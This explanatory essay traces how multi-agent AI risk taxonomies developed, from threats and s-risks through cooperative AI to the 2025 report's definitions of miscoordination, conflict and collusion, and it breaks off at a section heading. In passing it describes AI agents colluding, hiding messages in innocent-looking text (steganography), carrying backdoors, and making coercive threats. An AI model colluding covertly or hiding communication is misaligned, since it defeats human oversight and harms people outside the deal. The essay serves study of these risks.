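# How multi-agent risk taxonomies made AI conflict a mainstream safety concern

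## What are multi-agent AI risks, and who first worried about AI conflict?

Multi-agent AI risks are harms that arise from how AI systems interact, as distinct from harms that a single system could cause alone. They range from pricing programs that push each other to set absurd prices to military systems that threaten each other. General AI safety research now covers these risks, but some early advocates of work on AI conflict were motivated by a less familiar worry, that such conflict could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

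In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let 69 of its employees trade their belongings through AI agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Separate Claude agents then bargained in a chat channel without human intervention and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent asked about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. Another, whose owner had told it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, countered with $55, and they settled on $65.

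In this field, an *agent* is an AI system that pursues goals with some autonomy, and its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. *Alignment*, in the narrow sense, means that an agent acts on its own principal's values and preferences. The bike agents seem to have done this well enough, but others did less well. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel with books, agents had only a five-minute chat to go on, and their rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Better information would help with both problems, but a seller would still want a high price and a buyer a low one.

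That makes the bike sale a *mixed-motive setting*, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $30 and the buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so both want a deal but disagree about the price. Every such deal lies on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If the haggling breaks down, the outcome is off the frontier, because both could have done better.

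*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses this idea to define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that is off the frontier. The definition covers failed haggling as well as war, but it excludes any deal on the frontier, even a lopsided one. For example, when a smaller Claude model sold the same bike to the same buyer, it got only $38. The seller did much worse, but on the numbers supposed above the deal is still on the frontier, so it doesn't count as conflict.

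Two aligned agents, each faithfully serving its own principal, can still fail to reach a bargain that both principals would have welcomed. The loss is trivial when they are negotiating the sale of a bicycle, but the people who first wrote about conflict between AI systems had in mind agents that could do far more damage.

### Threats and astronomical suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research organisation working to reduce *s-risks* from advanced AI. An s-risk is a risk of suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. For example, a civilisation spread over thousands of planets, each about as happy and as miserable as Earth, would contain far more suffering than Earth does, but whether it counts as an s-risk depends on how much suffering one already expected the future to contain. The concept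 comes from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, though one can think an s-risk would be terrible without holding such a view.

Jesse Clifton wrote the Center's research agenda on the subject, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which dealt with AI powerful enough to cause a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Center thought s-risks might arise from malevolence, accidents or conflict, and it considered conflict one of the most important and neglected of these causes. Its main worry about conflict was strategic threats against altruistic values.

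The reasoning is roughly that an AI system with goals alien to ours would usually have no use for suffering. It might kill everyone in the way of the raw materials it wanted, but it would gain nothing by tormenting them. But an agent that wants concessions from another has reason to threaten whatever the other most wants to prevent, and if the other cares about sentient beings, their suffering is an obvious candidate. So even an agent indifferent to suffering has a motive to be able to cause it deliberately, and it may carry out its threat if the target refuses to give in. The potential harm grows with the power of the agents, and the Center pointed to the Cold War as evidence of how dangerous threats had already been between humans.

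Much of the agenda is about why very capable agents would end up carrying out threats or going to war, even though both are wasteful. An agent that carries out a threat loses something by doing so, and by then the target has already refused.

The agenda, which also ran online as a series of posts under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name, borrows its answer from political scientists who study war between rational states. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth *v* to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would do *c* worth of damage to each side. If they fight, the first can expect *pv* − *c* and the second (1 − *p*)*v* − *c*. Now suppose they both trust a war simulator in which the first country wins a fraction *p* of the runs, and they agree to give the whole territory to the winner of a single run. Their expected payoffs become *pv* and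 (1 − *p*)*v*, so each side is better off by *c*. If the territory is worth 100, the first country has a 70% chance of winning and war would do 20 worth of damage to each side, the expected payoffs rise from 50 and 10 with fighting to 70 and 30 with the simulation.

An indivisible prize is therefore a poor explanation for war, since the parties could hold the lottery. They might not hold it if the loser cannot credibly commit to accepting the result, or if each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. The agenda proposes to study both obstacles in AI systems.

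AI could make either of them better or worse. Software agents might be able to inspect each other's source code, which would make both promises and threats easier to believe. The agenda uses the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, so both have reason to do it first, and if both do it they crash. AI systems (or the humans who run them) might likewise hurry to commit themselves to threats before anyone else does, a pattern known as a *commitment race*. Transparency can encourage this, because a driver has more reason to throw out the wheel if the other driver can see it go. But a country that watches its rival closely may also catch it building a doomsday device in time to object. The agenda leaves open when transparency helps on balance.

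It also considers a little-discussed proposal called *surrogate goals*, in which an agent commits in advance to respond to threats against a harmless stand-in as though they were threats against what it really values. This gives a threatener reason to target the stand-in, so if bargaining fails, they destroy something nobody minded losing.

How convincing this argument is depends partly on one's ethics. People who think s-risks dwarf every other concern have reason to look at conflict, because few other routes to deliberate suffering on that scale are plausible. To those who think s-risks are worse than extinction but not overwhelmingly worse, an AI system that doesn't care about humans may seem the likelier disaster, and work on preventing it may do more good. The argument was also speculative, because it reasoned from incentives at a time when nobody could watch powerful AI systems threaten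 each other. The Center claimed only that such threats "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering".

Very little of the technical programme depends on the ethical premise, though. The war simulator and the commitment race are just as interesting to someone who only wants to avoid a war.

### Extinction, and failures already under way

Five months after the Center's agenda, Critch and Krueger (2020) also reached multi-agent problems in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, but they started by asking how technical AI research could lower the risk of human extinction. They observed that most safety work dealt with one human delegating to one AI system. They expected that arrangement to be short-lived because, once somebody found a way to delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders would want a share in controlling it, its makers would want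 to sell copies, and rival groups would reproduce it. They called this the *multiplicity thesis* and concluded that researchers should prepare early for many people delegating to many systems.

On this account, extinction doesn't require anyone to fight. In one of their scenarios, Group A deploys a system that manages machine-learning development but lacks some key ability. Group B, working separately, releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes able to transform the Earth in ways that humans cannot stop. Neither group intended to build such a system, so neither worked to make it safe for humans.

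Critch and Krueger were careful not to predict this. They cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, as grounds for optimism because it came only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cited a reason for concern, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden stock-market collapse that they traced to competing traders' algorithms. They recommended thinking through the technical problems before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. That recommendation is hard to object to, but it leaves largely open how much effort the problems deserve compared with others.

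They chose extinction over global catastrophe in general because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it matters. Broad agreement was thus already a criterion in 2020, and an agenda built around s-risks has more trouble meeting it, since people differ a good deal about how much priority to give suffering.

The most down-to-earth of the early documents is also the oldest. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, started from a familiar weakness of AI systems: they optimise a measurable stand-in for their goal, and the stand-in comes apart from the goal under pressure. He argued that other agents make this worse, and he listed five ways it can happen:

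- *Accidental steering*: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- *Coordination failure*: agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible.
- *Adversarial optimisation*: one agent exploits the gaps in another's picture of the world.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: an opponent feeds a victim false evidence, or hides true evidence from it.
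- *Goal co-option*: an opponent takes control of the machinery that the victim runs on or relies on.

One of his toy models shows how the first of these works even among collaborators. Each agent chooses a quantity, *x*. If the total is at or below a threshold *T*, every agent's result is a constant *a* plus the total. Above the threshold, it is *a* minus the total. Suppose there are four agents, *a* is 0 and *T* is 10. If each agent chooses 2, the total is 8 and everyone gets 8. If each raises its quantity to 3, the total is 12 and everyone gets −12. No agent can see what the others have chosen, and up to the threshold every increase looks like an improvement. Manheim compared this to overfishing, where each fleet sees only its local fish and the population collapses in all regions at once.

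In his best-known real example, two pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices and drove an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. This supported Manheim's claim that multi-agent failure is already a problem and will get worse as such systems spread. He conceded that the failures so far had done little damage, and he accepted the arguments that a single dominant AI system is the more important source of existential risk. His argument for taking multi-agent failure seriously therefore rests on a trend, and a reader in 2018 could have accepted the examples while doubting where the trend led.

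The dates make it hard to name a single originator. Manheim's list predates the Center's agenda by more than a year and does not draw on the idea of s-risks. But much of what he describes is malfunction or manipulation rather than failed bargaining, and the agenda cites work on surrogate goals from as early as 2017. It also cites machine-learning studies of cooperation from the same year, so the suffering-focused researchers were not alone in studying related problems early on. They seem to differ from the others in how much weight they put on threats between powerful agents.

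Later work draws on all three documents. Hammond and colleagues call Manheim's paper the most similar to their own and Clifton's agenda highly relevant. Clifton is also one of their co-authors, affiliated with both the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report. But Hammond and colleagues appeal to safety in general, and they say they want more concrete, smaller-scale examples than the catastrophes in ARCHES. A 2020 agenda for *cooperative AI*, meaning AI research that helps humans and machines improve their joint welfare, had already made its case without s-risks.

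The Center on Long-Term Risk did not treat research with other motives as a rival programme. A later account of its work described making powerful systems more cooperative as "robustly valuable for everybody" with an interest in the long-run future, and cited ARCHES and the cooperative AI agenda as examples of work with other motives. If that is right, justifying the work by welfare and safety, which almost everyone values, may change little except who is willing to join and fund it. It could also affect what researchers work on. Someone who wants above all to prevent the worst suffering will probably start with threats and surrogate goals. Someone who wants to raise joint welfare might never get to those, because there are so many failed bargains and runaway prices to deal with first.

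## How did the 2020 agenda argue for cooperative AI?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) made joint welfare the goal and called on other researchers to treat cooperative AI as a field in its own right. The eight researchers who wrote it came mostly from machine learning. Seven worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Allan Dafoe was at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Their first draft dates from August 2019, before the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda or ARCHES appeared.

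They did not set out their argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Cooperation problems, in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so, are everywhere and costly.
2. AI systems will take part in more and more of them.
3. AI research has favoured zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and so has neglected cooperation.
4. The norms and protocols of early AI systems may lock in, so it is better to start soon.
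5. A field devoted to cooperation is therefore worth a bet.

### How well the premises hold up

Dafoe and colleagues begin with self-driving cars to show that cooperation problems are everywhere. A car in heavy traffic needs to cross several lanes, and another driver would make room if she were sure it would keep moving and not stay in front of her. A driver waiting for a parking space blocks the road, but he would let the drivers behind him pass if he could trust them not to take the space. In both cases people lose time because one side can't make a credible promise to the other.

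Dafoe and colleagues use pandemic preparedness as their global example. They put the deaths from COVID-19 in the millions and the economic damage in the tens of trillions of dollars, and attribute the world's poor preparation partly to failures of cooperation. Countries would gain by pooling medical supplies, for instance, but in a crisis each would be under great pressure to keep its own. Dafoe and colleagues don't estimate how much of the damage better cooperation would have prevented, and they concede that global problems would not be the field's immediate focus. The example therefore shows that the stakes can be enormous, but is little help in estimating how much harm AI research could prevent.

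Dafoe and colleagues also offer a more abstract argument, based on a map of simple games. In each game, two players each choose between two moves, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst. There are 144 distinct games of this kind, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. The exceptions, which Dafoe and colleagues don't count, are the games in which one player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings, and 24 of those pairs are exact reversals. If we ignore differences that come only from relabelling the moves, the 576 pairs reduce to 144 games and the 24 reversals to 6, or about 4% of the games.

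But this is a count of possible games, which people don't encounter at random. The players' common interest may also be very small, such as ranking the same outcome last. And in some mixed-motive games the players can cooperate but reach a good outcome without any help, so there is no problem to solve. Dafoe and colleagues also believe that pure conflict is rare in the real world. They are probably right, if only because pure conflict is unlikely once there are three players. Two of them can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third.

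The 2020 agenda supported its claim about zero-sum games with citation data. It used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers roughly by the kind of situation studied, then looked at which kinds each field cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (in which agents learn by trial and error), about 10–15% of outgoing multi-agent citations went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

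That is a large relative difference, but even in machine learning such work received a small minority of the citations. Keywords also can't be used to tell whether someone cites a chess paper out of interest in chess or to use its algorithm. Two-player zero-sum games are mathematically convenient because the strategy with the best worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently. Techniques developed for these games can also be useful in other settings. Dafoe and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimisation, which came from poker research and later improved performance in mixed-motive settings. Their evidence supports the claim that machine learning leaned towards conflict, but it doesn't show that the effort was wasted.

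*Cooperating with machines* (2018) made the same complaint, noting how often researchers measured progress by victories over humans at chess, poker or Go. It also described an algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with a way of sending signals. In a variety of repeated two-player games, this algorithm cooperated with people at levels that rivalled cooperation between humans, so progress on the neglected problems was possible.

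The agenda relied on a forecast that AI systems would take part in more cooperation problems. Dafoe and colleagues cited self-driving cars and personal assistants, and noted that cars which handled other autonomous vehicles well had struggled with assertive humans who inched forward at intersections. The forecast has held up. Anthropic employees have since let AI agents haggle over their belongings, and *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* describes a general shift from exchanges between one model and one user to interactions among many parties with mixed motives.

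The worry about lock-in is the least supported, with a single paragraph and no citations. Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, precedents and protocols, which are hard to change once everybody relies on them. In a country that drives on the left, for example, people keep left because everyone else does, whether or not it was the better choice originally. The argument is plausible, but they give no example of AI systems getting stuck with a bad convention. Lock-in is also a reason to be careful about setting standards early, when researchers know least about which ones are good.

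These arguments don't by themselves show that a new field was needed. Multi-agent research was already decades old, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that Kraus had urged researchers in 1997 to study mixed motives. They argued that a research field is a bet about which conversations will be productive, and they thought the existing work lacked a common goal, a shared vocabulary and regular contact with the other sciences that study cooperation. They also thought recent progress in deep learning made it a good time to return to problems whose complexity had slowed earlier researchers. They didn't compare building this field with other work the same people could do.

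The argument also needs an unstated premise, that AI systems won't become good at cooperating anyway as they become more capable. Rob Wiblin questioned this in a later interview with Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, arguing that an agent that can't cooperate is bad at its job, so there is commercial pressure to fix the problem. Dafoe agreed that almost any way of developing AI would produce some cooperative skill. He claimed only that investing early would produce more of it by the time powerful systems arrive.

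He also questioned what he called the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", the idea that a sufficiently general AI would be so good at cooperation that global coordination problems would resolve themselves. Humans have similar goals and can read each other's faces, but AI systems might have alien goals and backdoors, hidden triggers that completely change how they behave. An agent might therefore fail to win others' trust even if it let them inspect its internals. These are reasons to doubt the hypothesis rather than evidence against it, so the case for the field still depends largely on timing.

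### The four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues organise the proposed research around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate these with small games. The first shows how a failure of understanding can hurt two agents who agree about the best outcome. In this game, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

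| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better by choosing C whatever Row does. It gets 1 if Row also chooses C and 0.5 if Row doesn't, while Column gets 0 with the other problem either way. Row mainly wants to work on the same problem as Column and is happy with either one. If Row knew Column's payoffs, it would choose C and both would get 1.

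Now suppose Row doesn't know what Column wants, and thinks Column will choose C with probability *p*. Choosing C is worth *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) to Row, and choosing D is worth 1 − *p*. Row should therefore choose C only if *p* is at least 11/21, or about 52%. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose C or D, D looks slightly better, at 0.5 against 0.45, and Row chooses it. Column still chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Their combined payoff is 1.5 lower because Row didn't know what Column wanted.

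Greater understanding can make people less cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma that lasts for a known number of rounds, players who reason far enough ahead see no point in cooperating in the last round, so they see none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people contributed more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly.

Sometimes both players know all the payoffs and still need *communication*. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets −1.2, and one who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Each should hunt stag only if the other seems at least 55% likely to do the same, so two cautious hunters may both settle for hare. If one hunter can say "stag" and the other understands and believes it, both want to hunt stag. In practice, the parties also need a common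 vocabulary and a fast enough channel. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, which is why Moscow and Washington later installed a hotline.

Talk is less useful when interests clash. In Chicken, the driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk doesn't help at all. The players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other says. It would help if one player could make a *commitment* to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other would then get 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and so would cooperate. Contracts, reputations or tamper-proof hardware can provide such commitments. Dafoe and colleagues draw here on the same political science of war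 as Clifton's agenda.

*Institutions* are the rules and expectations that make the other three possible or change the game itself, from driving on one side of the road to courts and constitutions. Repetition is a simple way to change a game. Suppose that each round of the prisoner's dilemma has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and that a player never cooperates again after the other defects. If both keep cooperating, each gets 1 per round for an average of two rounds, or 2 in total. A player who defects in the first round gets 1.5 and nothing afterwards.

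Studying institutions means asking what would be good for a whole population, whereas the other capabilities mostly concern a single agent's competence. Dafoe and colleagues mention political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that changing the game is the harder and more important task. Some recent work addresses that task, including Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, which introduces CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that might sustain cooperation among agents built on language models.

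### Horizontal coordination and the choice of a name

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish this work from alignment research, which it can resemble. Alignment deals with *vertical* coordination problems, between a human principal and a machine agent, where the human's wishes take priority, while cooperative AI deals with *horizontal* ones, between two or more principals whose preferences all count. When Anthropic's employees traded their belongings through Claude, getting Claude to pursue what the seller wanted was a vertical problem, and getting the seller and the buyer to agree was a horizontal one.

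Alignment research works on the vertical problem of getting an AI system to do what its principal wants, while cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given and concentrates on the horizontal problem of how they cooperate with each other. Dafoe and colleagues say that alignment researchers give relatively little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. Dafoe later built on the vertical-horizontal distinction to argue that alignment alone isn't enough for good outcomes.

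Cooperative AI and alignment overlap somewhat. An agent needs to learn human preferences both to serve its principal and to bargain with other people, so Dafoe and colleagues include preference learning under "understanding" while recognising it as an alignment problem. Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought that AI systems that better understand how to cooperate with humans should also be easier to align. His view supports the research, but it also makes it harder to divide the work between the two fields.

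Dafoe and colleagues take preferences as given, which lets them describe their problem as "relatively well defined and unambiguous". This is true when everybody prefers the same outcome, but less clearly so when several deals would improve on no deal. The folding bike from the first section could sell for $38 or $65, and both prices leave the buyer and the seller better off than no sale, so the goal of raising joint welfare doesn't settle which price is right. Agents with different ideas of fairness might each insist on a different price and get nothing. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe and Clifton later wrote with Stastny, Riché and colleagues, acknowledges this difficulty.

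Dafoe and colleagues considered naming the field "multi-agent AI", "game theory" or "strategic interaction", but objected that these labels do not convey the social goal of the research. They preferred "cooperative AI" because it names what researchers hope to achieve, as "AI safety", "fairness" and "interpretability" do. Such a name helps to recruit people and reminds them what the work is for.

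Dafoe and colleagues warned that without a precise scope, the term "cooperative AI" could acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning". In *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*, a staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, later described running into many different definitions. Several of the definitions listed there closely match phrases from the 2020 agenda.

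The word "cooperative" also suggests kindness. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe explained that the aim was to make AI good at solving cooperation problems, not to make it nice or generous. An experiment with 1,152 people, published as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, gives some reason to separate that skill from niceness. People usually cooperate less with machines than with each other. In the experiment, they cooperated with "fair" agents about as much as with humans, even though those agents occasionally broke their promises, but they cooperated less with "cooperative" agents.

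### Can cooperative skill be separated from coercive skill?

Dafoe and colleagues devoted a section to the possible harms of greater skill at cooperation. Such skill helps the cooperating agents, more or less by definition, but it may harm other people. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trade with each other. Firms can collude to keep prices high, and Dafoe and colleagues cite work suggesting that pricing algorithms might make this easier even without explicit communication. If joint welfare means the welfare of the agents in the interaction, a cartel that raises its members' profits counts as successful cooperation. The field has since begun working to prevent some kinds of cooperation, and the Foundation has made detecting and preventing collusion between AI models a funding priority.

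A second worry is that the skills agents need to cooperate also help them coerce. An agent can use its understanding of what others want to work out what they fear, and its ability to make credible promises also lets it make credible threats. Cooperation may even depend on coercion, since contracts work partly because courts punish those who break them. Competition is also hard to remove. Rivalry between groups has plausibly driven much of the evolution of cooperation, so setting teams of agents against each other might be a good way to teach them to work together, but it would also make them better at fighting.

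Against all this, Dafoe and colleagues offer the hypothesis that large and widely shared increases in cooperative skill are beneficial on the whole. They have three arguments:

- The direct effect of cooperation is to benefit those who cooperate, and harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller.
- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody gets them, much as two chess players who train together don't change the balance between them, while gains in cooperative skill add up.
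- Large cooperative structures seem to have done better in history than small parasitic ones, from multicellular organisms to modern states.

The agenda relies mainly on the argument that gains in coercive skill cancel out, which requires the skills to spread evenly. If one company's agents learn to bargain and threaten much better than everyone else's, the gains don't cancel. The argument also works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive capabilities, Dafoe and colleagues appeal to deterrence and observe that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, because the leaders who had them moderated their aggression. Dafoe sounded less reassured in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he said that American and Soviet leaders' willingness to gamble over nuclear war had arguably caused more expected harm than the world wars. That gamble was dangerous even though it turned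 out well, and deterrence between AI systems could be too.

The historical argument has a similar weakness. If competition between groups drove the growth of larger cooperative structures, as Dafoe and colleagues think plausible, the same history also shows groups becoming better at defeating outsiders. Their remaining argument, about direct effects, is a reasonable starting point, but they acknowledge that its strength depends on social context.

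Commitment most clearly shows whether one can teach agents to cooperate without teaching them to coerce. Suppose that, in the same prisoner's dilemma, Row has a device that binds it to any rule it likes. It could promise to cooperate if and only if Column does, and then both get 1. But it could also commit to cooperating with a probability of only 40% if Column cooperates, and defecting if Column defects. Column now gets 0.1 on average by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it should cooperate, which gives Row an average of 1.3. The device that makes mutual cooperation possible also lets Row take nearly all the benefit. Column is still better off than if both had defected, so even this outcome counts as an improvement in joint welfare.

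Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for capabilities that favour cooperation. One candidate is a commitment that takes effect only if several parties consent, such as a contract. Requiring consent would rule out Row's greedy rule, unless Column agreed to it for lack of a better option. It wouldn't protect outsiders, though, since a cartel agreement is also a contract. Another candidate is "cheap talk", messages that use up no resources and bind nobody. A listener can ignore these if they do more harm than good, but may not realise when it is being deceived.

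Clifton, by then also an analyst at the Cooperative AI Foundation, pressed the objection further with Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London. At the Foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, they argued that it should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" and said it would require a rigorous way to define and measure such progress, on which their work was still at an early stage. The Foundation has also sought research on how far the beneficial capabilities can be developed separately from the dangerous ones, so it seems to regard the question as open.

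Mechanisms look more promising than skills. Understanding other agents is useful for both good and bad purposes, and it is hard to see how training could teach only the good uses. A mechanism can limit what an agent does with its understanding. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe imagined two AI delegates bargaining in a sealed box that lets out only a proposed deal or the news that there is none. Neither side could then exploit what its delegate had learned about the other. Somebody would still have to build a box that both sides trusted and make sure that the deal didn't harm a third party.

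### The case in *Nature*

In May 2021 Dafoe and three of his co-authors, including Kate Larson, joined Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz in making the case to a general scientific audience. Their four-page *Nature* commentary was called "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's summary, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they started with familiar technology such as AI assistants and recommendation algorithms, which interact with billions of people every day but have little understanding of humans. As such systems spread through roads, financial markets, communications and security, those that deal badly with people could disrupt personal and social relationships "in disastrous ways". They therefore called for a science of cooperative AI that would draw on fields such as psychology, law, history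 and economics.

The 2020 agenda had mostly described an opportunity, so the commentary's talk of disaster was a change of emphasis. The commentary was also firmer about the default outcome, arguing that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Dafoe defended a weaker claim in his later interview. Larson expressed the complaint without game theory by describing the current approach as "methodological individualism", a description she discussed with the University of Waterloo's *Research Spotlight*.

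The commentary grouped the work by who was cooperating: AI systems with each other, AI systems with people, or people with the help of AI. The last group includes machine translation, which lets people work together without a shared language. This grouping made the proposal easier to grasp than a list of abstract capabilities, and it gave scientists with no interest in autonomous agents a reason to care. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, with an initial philanthropic commitment of $15 million.

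Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his personal views, thought all three kinds of cooperation were worth pursuing and was most positive about helping humans cooperate. He was less sure about multi-agent reinforcement learning, which the commentary promoted as a way to get AI systems to cooperate with each other. He could imagine it being better to train a large language model first and then use human judgments to make it cooperative, which is closer to how developers later built AI assistants.

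Shah also considered what the commentary meant for existential risk. He thought that agents with more cooperative intelligence should be less likely to fall into conflict, failed bargains or commitment races, which were the problems Clifton's agenda had raised. In the same issue of the newsletter, he summarised recent research from the Center on Long-Term Risk and described its general theme as cooperative AI, with a focus on work that helps avert s-risks.

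## How does the 2025 report define miscoordination, conflict and collusion?

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Its 44 authors include several people who wrote the 2020 agenda or the *Nature* commentary. The agenda had mostly described the capabilities agents need to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues described how groups of agents fail. They also gave more prominence to the risk that agents may cooperate when they shouldn't, which the agenda had discussed as a possible downside.

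*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* classifies failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether their objectives are identical, overlapping or completely opposed. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate even though we want them to. *Conflict* is the same failure among agents whose objectives only overlap. *Collusion* is cooperation we don't want between agents whose objectives are overlapping or identical.

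### One game and three kinds of failure

A small game can show all three. Each player either cooperates or defects, and Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so two self-interested players will both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

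Suppose the players are fishing fleets on the same lake, and cooperating means keeping to a catch limit. If both ignore the limit, the stock collapses and they end up at (1, 1). Both would have preferred (3, 3), so (1, 1) is off the Pareto frontier, and Hammond and colleagues call it conflict. Neither fleet has to attack the other or even know it exists. The category also includes lawsuits, wars, and countries competing to weaken their laws.

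Now suppose the players are two shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high. The shops' payoffs are the same as the fleets', but the outcome also affects their customers, who gain nothing when both shops charge high prices, 4 when one undercuts the other, and 8 when both charge low prices. Shops and customers together get 6 if the shops cooperate and 10 if both compete. The outcome (3, 3) is now collusion, and (1, 1), which was a disaster for the fleets, is an ordinary competitive market.

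Once we count the customers, every outcome in the table is on the Pareto frontier, because moving from any outcome to another makes somebody worse off. The test for conflict therefore can't distinguish a cartel from healthy competition. Somebody has to decide whose interests count and whether the agents ought to be cooperating before the report's first question can be answered. That decision is usually easy in markets, but it is harder when, for example, two companies' agents share safety information that also helps them keep out a competitor. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper about collusion between language models in markets, mentions this "boundary problem" between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open challenge.

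Hammond and colleagues define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The word usually refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and in the classic examples the parties also break a law or an ethical standard. Hammond and colleagues drop these conditions because it may make no sense to say that a simple pricing algorithm intends to collude, and existing law may not cover what it does. Lawyers and economists also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't, but that distinction may not hold for agents that communicate very differently from humans. The main example outside markets is *steganography*, in which agents hide messages to each other inside innocent-looking text.

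Miscoordination needs a different table, one in which the players' payoffs are identical. The payoffs above are only symmetric, meaning that Row and Column face the same choice. Two people who want a prize that only one can win have symmetric objectives, while team-mates who win or lose it together have identical ones, at least regarding the prize. Replacing both lopsided outcomes with (0, 0) makes the payoffs identical. Both players now get 3, 1 or 0 together and agree that 3 is best. But if each expects the other to defect, both will defect and get 1, and if they guess wrong about each other, they get 0. Both results are miscoordination. The outcome (1, 1) therefore counts as conflict when the players are fleets, as an ordinary market when they are shops, and as miscoordination when they are a team.

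Agents with the same objective get into difficulty when the right move depends on what the others are doing, as it does when drivers choose a side of the road. Hammond and colleagues call this the problem of *incompatible strategies*. The two fleets wouldn't face it if they split their total catch equally. Each would get 3 if both kept to the limit, 2.5 if only one did and 1 if neither did, so keeping to the limit would be best whatever the other fleet did. Hammond and colleagues also describe *credit assignment*, where several agents learn at the same time and it is hard to tell whose action led to success, and *limited interactions*, where agents meet for the first time or have only a split second to act, and so can't learn each other's habits.

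According to the 2025 report, miscoordination should become less of a problem as AI systems improve. Agents that want the same thing have no reason to lie to each other, so if they can talk, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow. But in conflict and collusion, the agents' objectives are at odds with the result we want, and more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

The remaining case is agents with completely opposed objectives, as in a zero-sum game. If every outcome in the table divided the same total of 6 between the players, every outcome would be on the frontier, and the players could not gain jointly by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues therefore leave out cases where the objectives are completely opposed but we want the agents to cooperate. As a result, the games that theorists call "pure conflict" can never produce "conflict" in the report's sense.

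The exclusion is less clear-cut with three or more players. In a talk given while the report was still being drafted, its lead author, Lewis Hammond, said that smaller groups can still cooperate in such games. For example, two poker players can share information about their hands and cheat a third. The other players don't want them to cooperate, so this would presumably count as collusion.

### Exploitation, restaurants and war

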